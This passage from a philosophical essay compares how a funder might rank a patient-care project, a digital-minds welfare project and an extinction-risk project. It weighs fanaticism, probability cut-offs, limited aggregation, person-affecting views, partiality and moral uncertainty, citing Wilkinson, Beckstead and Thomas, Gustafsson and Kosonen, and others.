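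Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered the proposal but could not see who should vote. A friend whose organisation favours choosing decision-makers by lottery had told him that this works only for the residents of a particular place or for the whole world, because people could join any other electorate to take control of the money. A colleague added that the usual arguments for democracy would support giving power to a much wider public than one self-selected movement. Another commenter noted that these arguments often start from the idea that states coerce their citizens, and thought the movement's situation was very different.

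These are good objections to giving effective altruists control, but they hardly answer Cremer and Kemp, who want ordinary citizens to judge policies that affect everyone. In the discussion under the post, one commenter said he had no better claim than the people of Kenya to decide who gets bednets there. That counts against control by the movement and by its donors. The argument about coercion is stronger when a foundation gives away bednets than when it helps shape government policy on a technology that could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

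Democratic control is also limited, because the people in Project F can't vote on whether to fund it. Digital minds might be able to vote one day, and then whichever mind copied itself fastest could hold a majority. Cremer and Kemp's argument from better judgment doesn't support that majority, because a million identical copies know no more than one.

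## Rules that limit what large sums may justify

A fund that accepts every number in its calculation can still refuse to choose a project just because it has the largest total. It then needs a rule about what totals can justify. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, and not all of them put the same one of the three projects first.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton defends treating very small probabilities as if they were zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. If the fund ignored any chance below one in a million, it would drop Project F, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference. It would keep Project D, whose systems have a 1% chance of being moral patients, and Project D's million life-years would still outweigh Project P's 100,000.

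Which project wins depends on the fund's probability threshold. If the threshold is below one in a billion, F wins. If it is between one in a billion and 1%, F is excluded and D wins. Above 1%, D is excluded too and P wins. The fund would need a reason for its threshold other than a preference for the winning project.

The appeal of a cut-off is clearest in extreme cases. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor who could spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly save one life, or spend it on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful digital lives possible. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson calls the general view fanaticism. It holds that for any certain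 benefit and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. He accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Monton argues against maximising expected value on the grounds that we only live once. The usual case for maximising it is that someone who makes enough independent bets will almost certainly average close to the expected value. But a person who spends a lifetime on one-in-a-billion bets will almost certainly win none of them. Wilkinson finds Monton's argument reasonable for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because countless people's decisions affect how the world goes. If a million funds each cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they cut it by a tenth of a percentage point. Zhao also appeals to long series of decisions in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, and argues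 that all but the most risk-averse agents would want us to maximise expected value throughout.

This reply works better for bednets than for F. The combined results of a million bednet charities will be close to the average, but human extinction is a single event, so the results of a million funds like F don't average out. Even if all million funds cooperate, there is a 99.9% chance that their money makes no difference to whether humanity dies out.

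Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson answers that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

The best argument against cut-offs is in Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. The man makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a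 ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unpleasant features. Under a reckless theory, the man should make all the trades. Under a timid theory, he should at some point refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in its probability. Under a non-transitive theory, he may prefer each ticket to the one before without preferring the last to the first.

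Cut-offs are timid, because with the line at one in a million, a chance just above it of saving a thousand people would beat a chance just below it of saving everyone who will ever live. Timid theories also make our choices depend on places we can never affect. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case where people may or may not exist in another galaxy. Because of that possibility, a timid theory can imply that it is not better to create a trillion times as many lives here with a trillion times the probability. Wilkinson similarly objects that the history of ancient Egypt shouldn't affect which charity to support today.

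Simple cut-offs also fail when value is spread across many unlikely outcomes. In a raffle with ten million equally likely prizes, all different and all valuable, a rule that ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million would ignore every prize and treat the ticket as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting, which ignores an outcome only if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, falls below the cut-off. Ignored outcomes can still break ties. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure of this kind either still gives fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences.

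Tail discounting is more embarrassing for the fund because it readmits Project F. In the original case, humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years whatever the fund does. That is a thousand times the cut-off, so the long future isn't an extreme outcome, and F slightly raises a probability that the fund already counts. To exclude F, the fund has to apply the cut-off to the chance that its own grant makes the difference. But under that rule, a company could split one dangerous scheme into a thousand small steps and ignore the risk of each. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable events stop distinguishing a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one. For example, engineers who had reduced the risk of a meltdown to below the cut-off would have no reason to reduce it further.

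Reckless theories are also hard to accept, because they rank any chance of an infinite benefit, however tiny, above every finite certainty, as Beckstead and Thomas show. According to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should prefer a middle position, "permissivism", on which a person's preferences are incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. A permissivist fund could choose either P or F without making a mistake, but it could give a patient little explanation of why it chose F.

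### Limiting aggregation

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a rule that addresses the patients' complaint that beings with almost nothing at stake outweigh them. Everyone affected has a claim to be helped, and the claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. We compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side and discard it if it is far weaker. Then we add up the claims that remain. Enough people facing paralysis might outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could.

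The rule puts Project P first. Each patient's claim is worth 50 years, while the expected gain is about nine hours (0.001 of a year) for each system in Project D and about a second and a half for each possible person in Project F. The claims in D and F are so weak that their number doesn't matter, and P would still come first if F had 10²⁴ people at stake. Emma Curran, applying this reasoning to the far future, argues that projects to prevent catastrophes typically give future people only very weak claims. Karri Heikkinen also thinks this reasoning seriously challenges strong longtermism.

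These figures measure claims before anyone knows how things will turn out, which philosophers call the ex ante approach. An ugly consequence is that it can favor saving one known person over many people who can't yet be identified. Suppose a chemical leak gives each of ten million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, so that about a hundred will die. A government can either stop the leak or rescue one trapped miner, and everyone who is saved gains 50 years. Each of the ten million has a claim worth about four hours, while the miner's is worth 50 years, so the government rescues the miner and lets about a hundred people die.

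Under the ex post approach, we compare the claims people will have *after* the uncertainty is resolved. A hundred people, whoever they turn out to be, will each lose 50 years, so their claims are as strong as the miner's and there are more of them. The government should therefore stop the leak, which seems right.

The ex post approach could also make Project F eligible again. If the grant does prevent extinction, each future person gains a whole life, and a claim to 50 years is as strong as a patient's. The fund can then add up these claims, and 100,000 expected lives outweigh 2,000. The approach helps Project D less, because even if its systems are moral patients, each gains a tenth of a life-year, or about five weeks, which still looks like too weak a claim to set against one for 50 years.

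A defender of P can answer by discounting each claim according to the chance that anyone will have it. In the leak, about a hundred people will almost certainly have one, so the discount is negligible. In Project F, the grant has a one in a billion chance of saving anyone from extinction, so the discount brings each claim back down to a second and a half. Curran argues that future people's claims are weak on both the ex ante and the ex post approach.

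This seems the best version of the rule, since it saves both the hundred people and the patients. But its verdicts depend on how we group the risks. Five hundred million grants like F would together cut the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points, if their effects added up. Each future person's claim on the whole programme would be worth 25 years, which is surely strong enough to count. Yet the rule rejects every grant if the fund considers them one at a time. We also have to decide how weak a claim must be before we ignore it. If five years is just enough to compete with 50, then a billion people who would each gain slightly less than five years count for nothing, but they would count in full if each gained a day more.

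### Counting only people who exist anyway

The discussion so far has assumed that people who would otherwise never exist can have claims. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. Many supporters add that existing isn't better for a person than never existing, because there would have been nobody to be worse off. If so, bringing someone into existence does her no good, however happy she turns out to be.

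This removes nearly all the value of Project F. Only the eight expected lives among people alive now still count. If each gains 50 years, that is about 400 life-years, so P is 250 times as good as F. Project D keeps its full value because its systems already exist, and it now ranks first.

Creating a billion new digital minds with excellent lives would have no value in itself. That weakens the argument for filling the world with super-beneficiaries, but it doesn't protect humans from minds that copy themselves, because once the copies exist, their interests count like anyone else's.

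The non-identity problem is especially hard for this view, since nobody born under a damaging climate policy is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Some philosophers say that creating happy lives doesn't improve the world but creating miserable ones makes it worse. Gustafsson and Kosonen note in *Prudential Longtermism* that this asymmetry may also lead to longtermism, presumably because the future may hold very many miserable lives to prevent.

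Gustafsson and Kosonen's main argument is that the far future could matter most even if only present people count, because some present people might still be alive then. They first consider an anti-ageing treatment that stops the yearly risk of death from rising with age. In 2019, Americans aged 30 had a 0.13% chance of dying within a year. Someone who kept that risk for ever would have a life expectancy of about 770 years. If a 30-year-old has more than an 8% chance of using such a treatment successfully, most of her expected years of life are more than a century away.

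A stronger result would require the years after the next century to outweigh those before it by 10,000 to one. Anti-ageing can't deliver this unless the annual risk of death also falls to one in a million or less. Uploading might, because engineers could scan a person's brain, run it as a computer program and then make a great many copies.

The argument depends on whether the copies' lives are good for the original person. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare one copy that lives for four happy years with two copies that live for three happy years each. They argue that she should prefer the pair, although caring about the average would favor the single copy. Adding a second copy that lives for one happy year surely makes things no worse for her than having the single copy alone. Taking a year from the first copy and giving the second two more then raises the total from five years to six, so this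 is an improvement, and the result is the pair. If value for a person adds up across copies, even a small chance of a vast number of copies could outweigh everything else in her prospects. Gustafsson and Kosonen don't claim that the technology is likely to work.

Someone could object that she has no reason to care about a copy living on a server in the year 5000 in the way she cares about herself, since by then it may remember nothing of her life. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that concern may fade as memories do, but rely on the growing number of copies to make up for it.

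Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support Project F. Suppose each person alive now has a one-in-a-thousand chance of living an extra million years. That adds 1,000 years to everyone's expected gain from being saved. Project P is then worth 2,000 × 1,050 = 2.1 million life-years, while F rises only to 8 × 1,050 = 8,400. If the systems in Project D still gain just their one year, P is also worth more than D. This version of longtermism puts the patients first because they might live to see the far future. Its practical implications also differ. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that it favours faster progress in life extension and more willingness to take existential risks with AI, since fast progress could bring the technology while people now alive can still use it.

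### Favouring humans and contemporaries

A mother who saves her own child from a fire before a neighbour's doesn't think the neighbour's child matters less. She has a special reason to save hers, and the neighbour has the same kind of reason to save his. Perhaps humans can prefer humans, and people alive now can prefer each other, in the same way. This would give the patients priority without lowering anyone's moral status, whereas Floris's discount lowers the status of future people.

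Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that because we live human lives, "she's a human being" is already a reason to help someone, even if humans are no more important than other beings from the point of view of the universe. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would go better if they took charge of us or removed us. In his view, humans could take their own side without first refuting the aliens' calculations.

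In the fund's case, partiality towards humans counts against Project D but not Project F, because the people in Project F will be human too. Partiality towards contemporaries counts against Project F but not Project D, whose artificial systems are running now. To rank Project P first, the fund would have to favour *human contemporaries* by a factor of more than 50. Most people would not claim that much partiality for their country, though they might for their children.

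Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, looks for a reason to care less about people in the distant future. He rejects time itself as a reason. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present for tomorrow. Kinship isn't much of a reason either, since our descendants are always at least as closely related to us as an unrelated stranger alive now, and we ought to care a good deal about such strangers.

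His own argument begins with Leah, a Zen teacher who realises she has never valued Zen. Meditation bores her, and she loves modern dance. Riedener thinks her life is inauthentic because she organises it around something whose value she doesn't genuinely appreciate. He assumes that a good life consists partly of objective goods such as friendship and achievement, and that in a million years these will have changed beyond recognition. People may then enjoy "schmusic", performances in which magnets of different sizes move around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. He argues that we can't appreciate such goods for what they are, so caring about them as much as about our contemporaries' lives would make us like Leah. He also thinks the ways we can help distant people add less meaning to our own lives. He concludes that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do, but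 that we often ought to act for our contemporaries' sakes even when a longtermist project would do more good.

Leah's example may not carry over to extinction or suffering. Someone who doesn't understand schmusic can still see that it would be bad for its audience to die in agony. Riedener's argument also concerns how caring affects the person who cares. A patient might be glad to be saved and still find it odd that she owes her life to the donor's authenticity.

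A more serious worry about both kinds of partiality is that people have defended racism in the same way, saying they had nothing against anyone else and were only looking after their own. Williams thought racism differs from partiality towards humans because racists have rarely been content with "he's white" as a reason. They have invented facts about intelligence or character to support it, whereas "she's a human being" needs no such support. But a racist who stopped inventing facts and appealed only to loyalty would be no better. Riedener's argument faces a version of the same problem, since some donors find the music and religion of a distant country as alien as schmusic. He can answer that these donors could learn to appreciate that music and religion, which nobody can do with the culture of the year 1,000,000.

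The best defence of partiality is probably to limit it. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education, but he may not steal for her, and if he runs a hospital he may not move her up the queue. Partiality is easiest to accept when people use their own resources and have already given others what they are owed. That would allow a private donor to prefer human patients, but it wouldn't allow a government to write the preference into law. It also leaves open how much people owe to a billion systems that may be able to suffer. Digital minds could use the same argument to favour each other, which could leave humans worse off if those minds ever controlled most of the world's wealth.

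### Dividing resources between moral views

A trustee may be unsure which rule is right. One proposal, which philosophers call maximising expected choice-worthiness, is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. For each option, we multiply how strongly each moral view supports it by our confidence in that view, then add up the results. We then pick the option with the highest total.

Leave Project D aside for a moment, and suppose the trustee is 90% confident in the person-affecting view and 10% confident that every future life counts. Project P is worth 100,000 life-years on both views. Project F is worth 400 on the first and 5 million on the second, so its expected choice-worthiness is

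0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 5,000,000 = 500,360.

F has five times the expected value of the other project, although the trustee is fairly sure that F is nearly worthless. The two would be equal if she had 2% confidence in the view that counts every life. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a confidence of two in a trillion would be enough to make them equal. Beckstead and Thomas show more generally that if we handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, we will act recklessly whenever we have any confidence at all in a reckless theory.

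The method also needs a common scale for comparing theories. A supporter of limited aggregation thinks it is wrong to let the patients die for the sake of so many tiny benefits, but she has no figure in life-years for how wrong it is. Other methods avoid the comparison, for example by following the theory one finds most likely. Gustafsson and Kosonen object that these methods sometimes lower expected moral value according to every theory the person takes seriously, so they think we have to compare theories as well as we can.

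The trustee could instead divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each view. If the projects can be scaled down, 90% of the budget goes to P and saves 1,800 people, while 10% goes to F and cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. A view in which she has almost no confidence gets very little money, however large the numbers it contains. She also doesn't have to convert one theory's units into another's. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to give humans 0.01% of the future's resources is attractive for similar reasons.

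But a proportional split ignores differences in what is at stake. If one option would be disastrous according to one view, and the options are nearly equal according to the other, the second view still gets its full share. The fund could also end up paying for projects that cancel each other out. If it divides its money between the two kinds of longtermism, it might finance one group to slow AI down for safety and another to speed it up for life extension. And a hospital can't divide a ventilator. It could hold a lottery weighted by its confidence in each moral view, though the patient who loses may object to dying for that reason.

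### Whether rejecting one assumption is enough

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) argues that defeating longtermism by rejecting one premise is much harder than it looks. Critics often treat longtermism as a consequence of a single dubious premise, such as utilitarianism or expected value theory, in which case rejecting that premise should settle the matter, whatever the facts about the future.

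To favor the critics, he lets them assume that we can always benefit everyone alive now with certainty, that an attempt to improve the far future has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and that success changes the identity of every future person. They only have to deny that improving the future could ever be better under these conditions, however large the benefit. He shows that this denial conflicts with several sets of principles that seem innocuous.

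The simplest proof leaves out risk. Ann is alive now, and everyone else will live in the far future. A great life scores 1, an okay life scores 0, and a dash means the person never exists.

| | Ann | Bea | Cal | Dot | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present, okay future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Okay present, great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The rearranged outcome has the same people as the first, and Bea is better off while nobody is worse off, so it is better than the first. Like the last outcome, it contains two great lives and one okay life. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the rearranged and last outcomes are equally good, so the great future is better than the great present.

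Because someone might object that it matters who has which life, Wilkinson gives another proof that doesn't assume otherwise. It requires only that we can compare any two outcomes with the same number of people.

To add risk, he uses steps like the devil's trades. Each step makes the future lives much better and their probability slightly lower, until a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic future is better than the certainty of a great present. Avoiding this conclusion requires being timid or giving up transitivity. Another argument starts from what would be best for each future person. If a fantastic life is good enough, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one is better for her than the certainty of a great life, and the gamble makes nobody else worse off. Wilkinson extends most of the results to extinction by assuming, roughly, that adding an extremely happy person to an otherwise better outcome doesn't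 make it worse than the original.

He thinks the drawbacks of denying all this are too great, so critics should argue about the facts instead, as Thorstad does. If only 30 billion more people will ever be born, Project P beats Project F even without any of the rules above.

Wilkinson's proofs damage the person-affecting view more than the other rules. Its supporters have to reject the step from Bea to Dot and Eve. To escape the second proof, they must also say either that some equally large populations can't be compared or that "better than" isn't transitive. Some will accept that, but they would still face Gustafsson and Kosonen's argument, which involves only people who already exist.

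A cut-off at one in a million is consistent with Wilkinson's conclusion, since a 1 in 1,000 chance is well above it. The cut-off excludes Project F only because that one grant's chance of success is so small, and a larger programme could pass. To rule out the far future in principle, the cut-off would have to be above 1 in 1,000, and people who applied one that high would stop wearing seat belts.

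Limited aggregation and partiality are in a stronger position, because Wilkinson's claim is about which outcomes are better, and he says it doesn't tell us what we ought to do. A trustee could agree that F is the better gamble and still think she owes the money to people who have 50 years to lose. But limited aggregation wouldn't let her neglect the far future in general. Each future person in Wilkinson's examples has a great deal at stake, so their claims, if they have any, are strong enough to count. The rule protects the patients from Project F because the grant does so little for each possible person. It would offer them much less protection from a project with an even chance of saving humanity.
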